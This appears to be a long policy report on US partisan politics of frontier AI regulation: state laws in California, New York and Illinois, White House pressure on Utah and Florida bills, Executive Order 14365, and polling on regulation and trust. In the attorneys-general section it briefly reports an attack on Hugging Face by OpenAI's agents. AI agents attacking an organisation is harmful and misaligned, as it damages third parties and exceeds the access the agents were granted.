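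Committee chairs can subpoena documents and testimony from officials and companies without the minority's consent. WilmerHale expects Democrats to examine how the Commerce Department approved chip sales, whether the Defense Department's relations with frontier developers influenced its purchases, and what companies gave to Trump's White House ballroom project. These inquiries could produce the dated records of companies' dealings with officials that are needed to test the claim about access.

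Republicans have used the same powers against their own administration. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records for chip sales to China. The documents Democrats obtain will be better evidence than the conclusions they announce, because Democrats have a stronger political motive to look for favoritism in a Republican administration.

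The Senate majority can also refuse to confirm nominees. Republicans hold 44 seats, so a new commerce or defense secretary would need at least six Democratic votes to reach a tie that Vice President Vance could break. Senators could demand commitments on export licences or testing in return for their votes. But the president can fill many posts with acting officials for a time, and the federal testing center has had an acting director since July.

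Congress can also set conditions on agencies' budgets, for example by barring the Commerce Department from spending money on certain licences. These conditions have the force of law and need the president's signature, but Congress must pass funding bills every year. A subpoena is quicker but weaker, because officials can fight it in court for months and even a damaging disclosure leaves the licence or contract in place. The threat of disclosure may still affect decisions beforehand, as outside oversight may have done in one of the tariff programs that Fotak and colleagues studied.

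## State laws and the federal effort to override them

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have. Democrats control the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states. Republicans have the same control in Utah and Florida, where prominent AI bills failed in 2026. These outcomes match party control, but many Republican legislators voted for these bills, and the White House intervened against the two that failed.

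### California's vetoed bill and its successor

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to keep the ability to shut down their models. The governor and legislature would have appointed a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

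OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk said California should probably pass it. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), argued that the bill would stifle innovation and endanger California's place as the industry's global hub.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used. It would not have covered smaller, specialised systems, and he thought this could give the public a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

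Newsom then convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The table compares the two bills.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe; ability to shut down | Developer publishes and follows its own safety framework |
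| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Companies renting out computing power | Had duties of their own | No duties |
| Oversight | New state board | Incident reports to the existing Office of Emergency Services |

If Alder Systems, the hypothetical developer, had written a weak safety plan, SB 1047 would have let the state argue in court that the plan fell short of reasonable care, whereas Alder complies with SB 53 if it publishes the plan and does what it promised. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, an official analysis, calls SB 53 much narrower than the earlier bill and "very light-touch".

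Newsom signed SB 53 even though it still selects models by the computing power used to train them, which was his stated objection to the earlier bill. Its lighter duties and a softer response from industry better explain his decision. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European agreements instead, and Meta called the new law a positive step. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), Newsom said the law would build public trust while innovation continued.

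The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1 in May 2024, according to the website California Compute, but Democrats held 32 of the 40 seats, so the result is not evidence of Republican support. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that an early version of SB 53 passed the Senate 37–0. Democrats held 30 seats at the time, so at least seven Republicans must have voted for it.

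The final votes in September 2025 were 29–8 in the Senate and 59–7 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Most of the eight senators who voted against the bill were probably Republicans, who may have disliked the amendments or been influenced by Trump's action plan that July. But FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the Republicans Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez among the Assembly members who voted in favor.

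### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed both chambers in June 2025 with large majorities. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. The law requires large developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Hochul said it set a shared benchmark with California while the federal government lagged. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law and asked for a federal one.

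With SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

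The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52–5, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026). Democrats hold 40 of its 59 seats, so at least 12 of the 19 Republicans voted yes. The House passed it unanimously, according to Varona's *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (2026). Large developers had also become more supportive of audits by then or soon afterwards. Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that both the companies and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside auditing, according to Saxena.

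Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, said when he signed the bill on 6 July 2026 that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to (WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026)). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers sell the same models nationwide. Supporters see this as filling a gap that Congress left, while the White House objects that legislators in three states are making rules for the other 47.

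### The White House in Utah and Florida

Utah's HB 286 resembled the laws in Democratic states. Its sponsor, Republican representative Doug Fiefia, proposed requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. The bill also included civil penalties and protection for whistleblowers. A committee backed it unanimously, according to PYMNTS.

On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) said the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". Officials also talked to Fiefia several times and told him no amendment would satisfy them, according to *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, on the commentary site Model Republic. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor,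 said the White House had raised national security concerns without explaining them (KUER, 2026).

HB 286 never reached a floor vote, and Fiefia blamed the memo, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). Utah legislators kept advancing other AI bills, on chatbots and deepfakes. On 3 March, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, as Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reported.

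In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" that dealt more with consumers than with frontier models. It would have given parents controls over children's use of AI and barred state offices from using Chinese AI tools. The White House contacted the state's Republican House speaker, Daniel Perez, and his staff about opposing it, according to The Daily Signal's *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*. The Senate passed the bill in the regular session, but the House did not take it up. Perez said he agreed with the White House that the federal government should be in charge of AI regulation, the Miami Herald reported.

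DeSantis tried again in a special session that opened on 28 April. The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously, but Perez refused to consider it, saying no House member had filed a version. DeSantis accused House Republicans of serving a "Big Tech cartel", according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026).

The Florida case is weaker evidence of White House influence than the Utah one. The Florida House rejected DeSantis's vaccine bill on the same day, and Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026) treated both refusals as part of a growing split among Florida Republicans. Perez might have blocked the AI bill without any call from Washington. The House's Democratic leader, Fentrice Driskell, also feared a national patchwork of AI rules, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Not dead yet*.

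### How Executive Order 14365 works

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after Congress twice declined to override state AI laws. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) summarises the order's stated reasons, which were that 50 different sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders.

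The order's first tool is litigation. Trump told the attorney general, Pam Bondi, to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and she did so on 9 January 2026. The task force can argue that a state law interferes with trade between states, conflicts with existing federal rules or is unlawful in some other way. It consults David Sacks, among others, about which laws to challenge, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

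The Commerce Department was supposed to publish, by 11 March, a list of "onerous" state laws to target. The order itself named only Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

The order makes states with such laws ineligible for part of the $42 billion federal broadband program, specifically the funds left over once a state has paid for building networks. Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their own grants. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws, according to IAPP's *As US President Trump signs state AI executive order, legal questions remain*.

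The order's last step is a proposal for Congress. Officials were not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI, according to the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These exceptions apply only to what officials may ask Congress to do, and don't stop the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law or the White House from lobbying against one. That helps explain the apparent contradiction that Mintz (2026) saw in the administration's opposition to Utah's bill.

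The order itself left every state law in force, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) notes.

### Lawsuits and funding since the order

The Justice Department has backed two lawsuits against state AI laws. xAI brought both, and neither concerns a frontier law. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's case against Colorado, its first court action under the new policy. It argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended disparities by race and sex but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity (Justice Department).

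No court ruled on that argument. Colorado's attorney general, the Democrat Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and the judge paused the case at the request of all sides. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed a milder replacement based on notices to consumers. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but they had already delayed the original law in a special session Polis called in August 2025. A group he set up had also drafted substantial changes before the Justice Department stepped in, according to StateScoop.

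The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. As of 20 August 2026, a federal judge was still considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

The department's two interventions on behalf of xAI are weak evidence of favoritism, because xAI was the company that sued. Stronger evidence would be the department declining to support a similar suit by a company on bad terms with the White House. S&P Global reported that House Republicans Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy also asked the department to include the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law, among its targets, arguing that it made New York a "de facto national regulator".

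The federal government has not announced any penalty under its threat to withhold funding. About $21 billion of the broadband money remained in September 2026, but the agency in charge had not issued the guidance that must name the ineligible states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). On 30 September, Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that senators of both parties were pressing for the guidance. New Hampshire was waiting for nearly $200 million. The uncertainty may discourage some states from passing AI laws, though Illinois passed one anyway.

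The FTC voted 2–0 on 1 July to seek comments on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still listed a court ruling on the administration's theories as an open question.

### The attorneys general

In a letter published on 24 September 2026, 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. They cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which they said would probably have been criminal if a person had carried it out. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government investigations of incidents, with the findings made public, and international cooperation to pace AI development. They also wanted Congress to leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce the federal rules,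 according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

The group, led by New York's Letitia James, described itself as bipartisan, but its signers were overwhelmingly Democrats. Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond was the only Republican among the 24 signers from states. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* reported that 40 attorneys general had signed an earlier letter against preemption in May 2025 and 36 had signed another that November. The Republican-held offices of Utah and New Hampshire helped lead the November letter.

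One explanation is that Republican officials dislike losing power to Washington more than they want it to regulate AI. Another is that they became less willing to oppose the president. Of the 23 attorneys general who wrote to the FCC against preemption a week after Trump's order, only two were Republicans, from Tennessee and Utah, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). But some Republicans may have declined to sign because Weiser, who often opposes Trump in court, led the letter.

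### A conflict between parties or levels of government

Party predicts the result well if one looks only at which bills became law. Democratic governors signed all three frontier laws, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) found that Republican-led states were failing to pass AI bills more generally as the White House pressed for a national standard.

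The legislators' votes fit that account poorly. Most Republicans in the Illinois Senate voted for a law that requires audits, and Utah Republicans backed a disclosure bill in committee. Democrats, including Newsom and Polis, have also weakened or stopped AI rules. These cases suggest that many state politicians in both parties will accept disclosure rules, and that Republicans disagree more sharply over whether states should regulate AI at all.

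Party still mattered in that dispute because it gave the White House influence over Republican leaders that it lacked over Democratic ones. A one-sentence memo was apparently enough to sway leaders in Utah, while the Democratic governors Hochul and Pritzker signed their bills despite an executive order backed by a task force and billions of dollars. Republicans are divided on the issue, but the president's side has usually won so far.

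Utah is the most useful single case because the bill had unanimous committee support before the federal intervention and received no floor vote after it. The intervention may not have caused the bill to fail, since many bills die after committee approval without one. The case shows that some Republicans will support frontier AI rules, but one state is not enough to establish how often they would.

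Comparing states has further problems. California has the leading AI companies and Utah has none of them, and Florida's bill covered different subjects. New York and Illinois borrowed from California, so the three states' laws are not independent decisions. It would be better to compare the same state before and after a change in party control. The November 2026 elections created several such cases. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats gained six governorships and took the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

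## Opinion surveys and experiments

Republican leaders in Utah and Florida blocked AI bills that the White House opposed, yet most Republican voters tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI. Support is stronger among Democrats, but the size of the partisan gap varies widely from poll to poll, partly because wanting regulation, trusting the government to regulate and liking a particular company are separate opinions.

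### Whether people want regulation

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Seventy-seven percent of Democrats and 53% of Republicans answered "too little" (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026). Given the size of these groups, the 24-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points.

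Few people in either party thought the government had done too much (9% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans). The parties differed mainly in the share who thought the amount was about right, which was 39% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats. Respondents were judging Trump's government, so some Republicans may have been approving of the president rather than of the rules.

Annenberg repeated the question between 16 June and 19 July, mostly with the same people. The shares had barely changed, to 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Opinion on data centers changed much more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported that the share of Republicans opposing new data centers in their area rose from 39% to 54% in four months, although Trump wants more of them built. Zaller conceded in his later essay that leaders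 cannot easily shape some opinions, and this looks like one of them.

The spring survey also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better, and this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a gap of 66 points for prescription drug costs and gaps of 74 to 79 points for the other six issues. AI also had the highest share of respondents, 24%, who said Harris would have done about the same as Trump.

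ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* wrongly reported that the partisan gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing". The gap was 65 points on the Harris question and 24 points on the question about too little regulation. The Harris question is weak evidence of views on AI policy because it measures how people feel about two politicians.

### How wording and sponsors change the gap

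The partisan gap shrinks when pollsters propose a specific safeguard. In a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted AI programs to pass a government test before anyone used them for important decisions in areas such as health care, banking and hiring. Respondents had first read a briefing and arguments for and against, which experts from both sides had reviewed. The arguments against testing and audits, including a warning about innovation, convinced 59–69% of respondents, while the arguments in favor convinced 77–84%, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

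The method gives people more to think about than an ordinary poll, but it has weaknesses. The questionnaire, from the Program for Public Consultation, opened by telling people they would consider policies to "address concerns" about AI, which may have tilted their answers. The sample came from opt-in online panels, with a response rate of 7.9%. The question was about AI that makes decisions about individuals, and a voter might want a hiring program tested without wanting a frontier model delayed.

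The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) reported that 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules. Jacobson and colleagues' study of state legislators, however, suggested that a large new agency would divide the parties. Politicians may disagree about an agency that voters in both parties support, or that support may last only until the voters' own party leaders attack the idea.

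The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10–11 June 2026 (AIPI, *AI Crosstabs*, 2026). Democrats and Republicans were equally likely (72%) to support mandatory safety tests before release (Tech.co, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, 2026). But when the institute asked about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release, Democrats were 12 points more supportive than Republicans (Star-Telegram, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). The two proposals are close in substance, so small differences in wording can produce a gap of that size.

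Two polls from organizations with less of a stake in the results show the same range. Fox News (2026), whose polls a Democratic firm and a Republican firm conduct jointly, asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation. In October, the University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely Georgia voters for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) and asked whether the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.

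| Question | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Government should do more, rather than companies regulating themselves | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 (Georgia) | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| Formal review of the most advanced models before wide release | AI Policy Institute, in Star-Telegram | 76% | 64% | 12 |
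| Protect the public before promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| New federal agency for AI | Program for Public Consultation, July 2026 | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, in Tech.co, June 2026 | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Government test for AI that makes important decisions | Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | 81% | 84% | −3 |

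The partisan gap is above 20 points on the two questions about whether the government should do more in general, but mostly small on particular measures. Perhaps voters in both parties have similar views on AI but differ on the role of government. Another possibility is that almost anyone will support safety tests if they aren't asked to pay for them. The Maryland survey is some evidence against the second explanation, because its respondents had read about the costs.

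Sponsors also influence which questions surveys ask. The Institute for Family Studies opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. Its report, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), covers almost 6,200 people, with extra samples in five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. About 80% of respondents nationwide wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children, which is a hard proposal to oppose. Support was 62% on a less emotional question, whether state governments should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes.

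ITIF, the technology think tank that criticised the Sanders–Casar ban, made a similar complaint in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) about an AI survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm. ITIF objected that the firm had designed the survey to find the rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats". A survey with that purpose can still measure opinion accurately, but its choice of questions is a poor guide to what voters care about most.

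News organizations have less reason to want a particular result. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), Trump voters were generally more optimistic about AI than Harris voters but still doubted that the industry should develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters were "not buying this idea" that no regulation was best.

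Even polls without an obvious sponsor problem can disagree. A later Politico poll found that only 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 53% of Harris voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Annenberg found 54% opposition among Republicans that summer, but it asked about a data center "in your area" rather than within a specific distance, and Republicans and Trump voters are not quite the same group.

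### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The parties have swapped positions on trust. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and repeated two questions from 2024. The table shows the shares who had little or no confidence, as reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Republicans minus Democrats |
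|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% | +16 |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 61% | 74% | −13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | +1 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% | −12 |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government, but by 2026 they were 13 points less likely to do so. Doubt rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans, a combined swing of 29 points. These shifts partly offset each other, so doubt among the public as a whole rose by only 5 points, from 62% to 67%.

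Something similar may have happened in the Fox News polls. In January 2026, 63% of voters lacked confidence in federal regulation of AI, little changed since 2023, but 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident.

Neither party's voters have much faith in the companies. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters conducted for the advocacy group Demand Progress, 18% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety" (Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025)).

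### Do people simply judge who holds power?

The simplest explanation for Pew's result is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. If so, opinion should have shifted when the party in power changed, even before the new government had done much about AI.

The dates roughly fit. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported a Pew survey of 3,605 adults from 24 to 30 March 2025 in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The wording differed slightly from that of the 2024 and 2026 surveys, but Republicans were already the more trusting party two months after Trump took office and four months before the White House published its Action Plan.

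A daily survey found a related change even earlier. Since 18 April 2024, the sociologist Jason Jones has asked 11 people a day, recruited through the paid survey platform Prolific, how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". In *Support for AI Development* (2026), Jones analyses 8,551 answers given up to 31 May 2026. Average support among Republicans overtook that among Democrats in December 2024, after Trump had won the election but before he took office. Jones suggests, as a hypothesis for further study, that people's support for a powerful new technology depends on how much power their party has in Washington.

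The tracker collects only about 330 answers a month across both parties and independents, so the lines may have crossed somewhat earlier or later. It measures support for developing AI, and someone can favor both development and strict rules. Support in the whole sample fell from 0.99 to 0.46 over the two years, on a scale from −3 to +3, so the crossing does not mean that the country was becoming more supportive of AI development.

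These shifts in confidence are hard to attribute to partisanship alone because AI policy changed along with the party in power. Democrats who wanted binding rules had a good reason to lose confidence after Trump repealed Biden's AI order, whatever they thought of him. Policy explains the Republican shift less well. Most Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, yet their confidence in its ability to regulate had risen since 2024. Some people may also have changed parties between the two Pew surveys, which would move each party's average even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

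Party control of government explains other results less well. In March 2025, 54% of Democrats but only 33% of Republicans trusted the European Union, which neither party governs, to regulate AI effectively. Confidence in companies also shifted by 13 points, although elections don't change who runs OpenAI or Google. The executives' new closeness to Trump or Democrats' growing worry about jobs might explain that shift.

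Support for regulation has not switched parties as trust has. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, while Biden was president. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Local officials are not typical voters, but Democrats supported regulation more than Republicans did under a Democratic president and still do under a Republican one. The party in power therefore seems to affect whom people trust much more than whether they want regulation.

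From January 2027, Democrats will control Congress while Trump remains president, which will allow a better test. Pollsters could ask about confidence in Congress and in the president separately. If people judge by party control, Democrats' trust in Congress should rise while their trust in the president stays low. A Fox News poll from December 2025 gives a partial baseline. In it, 28% of voters said the industry itself should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

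Voters do not yet clearly prefer either party on AI. In April 2026, 51% preferred Democrats and 46% Republicans, a difference within the margin of error, according to Fox News. By October, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, according to an Associated Press poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, as did about half of Republicans, even though Trump had argued against slowing down.

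### How people see particular companies

Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about some AI companies but not others, according to the Axios Harris Poll, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap was 1 point, and it ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said that the AI companies had "all shifted to the right" in reputation, except Anthropic.

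The ratings are weak evidence that Republicans didn't mind Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration over its refusal to lift limits on military use of its models. The fieldwork ran from 13 February to 3 March 2026, so many people gave their ratings before the dispute reached its height. The raters were also unusual, because each person rated only companies they knew at least somewhat. Gottfried and colleagues found that just 6% of adults had used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

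The samples are also small. About 325 people rated each company, according to Axios. If 150 of them came from each party and individual scores typically varied by 20 points, chance alone could produce a gap of 4 or 5 points. OpenAI's 12-point gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but a 1-point gap is consistent with a modest preference in either direction. Harris changed its scoring method in 2026, but this moved the average company's score by only 0.1 points, so it probably explains little of OpenAI's shift.

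The parties were far apart when a poll described the dispute and named the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, Democrats sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 78% to 4%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

On 25 February 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,976 adults about military AI on behalf of ITIF. The same share of Democrats and Republicans, 81%, said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force (Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026)). In the same poll, 67% of all respondents said that companies had a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products even when the government disagreed, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

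Hegseth's name probably acted as an elite cue for Republicans. But the two pollsters also asked about different things. A Republican can want a human to control lethal weapons and still think the military, rather than its supplier, should make that rule. An experiment would have to vary only the name to show how much it affected the answers.

### AI use, job fears and ideology

Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do, apparently because they more often have degrees and work in jobs where AI is useful, and not because of their politics. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, used Gallup's survey panel of workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in the first quarter of 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they compared people with the same level of education. When they also accounted for occupation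 and industry, Republicans were slightly more likely to use AI frequently.

Bloom and Makridis found no significant partisan difference in the perceived risk of losing work to AI through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 points had opened by early 2026. Annenberg found a much wider gap in the same months, with 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried that AI could take their job or reduce their hours. This gap may be wider partly because worrying about shorter hours is easier to admit than expecting to be replaced. Both results suggest that Democrats and Republicans now see the economic threat differently, even when they do similar work.

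Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada what AI would do to prices, product quality and jobs (study in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, described in Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). They used a statistical method to group people by their patterns of answers and found four types of belief. People who expected AI to replace workers preferred policies that would delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on certain systems. Optimists preferred retraining and education.

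These beliefs matched existing party preferences, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit the division. Their questions were about the economy, however, and a voter who wants to protect office jobs may have no view on testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

A larger international study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026), found no such alignment with ideology. It surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory plans, which varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to government or companies, and operated nationally or internationally. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan if it put safety first. Whether they placed themselves on the left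 or the right made no significant difference to their choices or to whether they thought AI needed regulation.

This finding conflicts less with the American polls than it seems to, because Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology rather than party and combined all seven countries, including Brazil, Germany and India, which could hide a division within the United States. National averages can also hide party divisions. Lundgren and Tallberg's US respondents had no clear preference between national and international regulation. Voters in the May 2026 Fox News poll were also split overall, with 51% for coordinating with other countries and 49% for acting independently, but about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone.

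### Experiments on party cues

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned party cues on AI regulation, as Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus did for other policies, though several studies come close.

Toscano and Stone asked each respondent about one imaginary candidate for Congress, picking the candidate's party and position on AI at random. The candidate wanted to hold AI companies liable for harms to children, limit state AI regulation, or speed up permits for power plants serving data centers. Respondents said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

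Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state regulation hurt Republican candidates among Trump voters in the 17 states where Trump had done best, but helped them among Trump voters in strongly Democratic states. A Republican politician can therefore lose votes within the party over a position on AI regulation, at least in a survey. Toscano and Stone advise caution about relying on what people say they would do. Their experiment also measures how a policy affects support for a politician, so it doesn't test whether a politician can change support for a policy, as a cue experiment would.

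In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken economic belief with ChatGPT. They warned some participants, chosen at random, that the chatbot was biased against their party, and the warning made ChatGPT less persuasive. Partisan attacks can thus change how people respond to an AI product, but the experiment did not measure what rules they wanted for it.

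Two other experiments address polarization directly. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue. They found that people knew little about AI and that pessimism about its effect on jobs was widespread. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a study registered to run from 21 August to 1 November 2026, participants think about a particular part of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 among four organizations. Neither experiment isolates the influence of party leaders.

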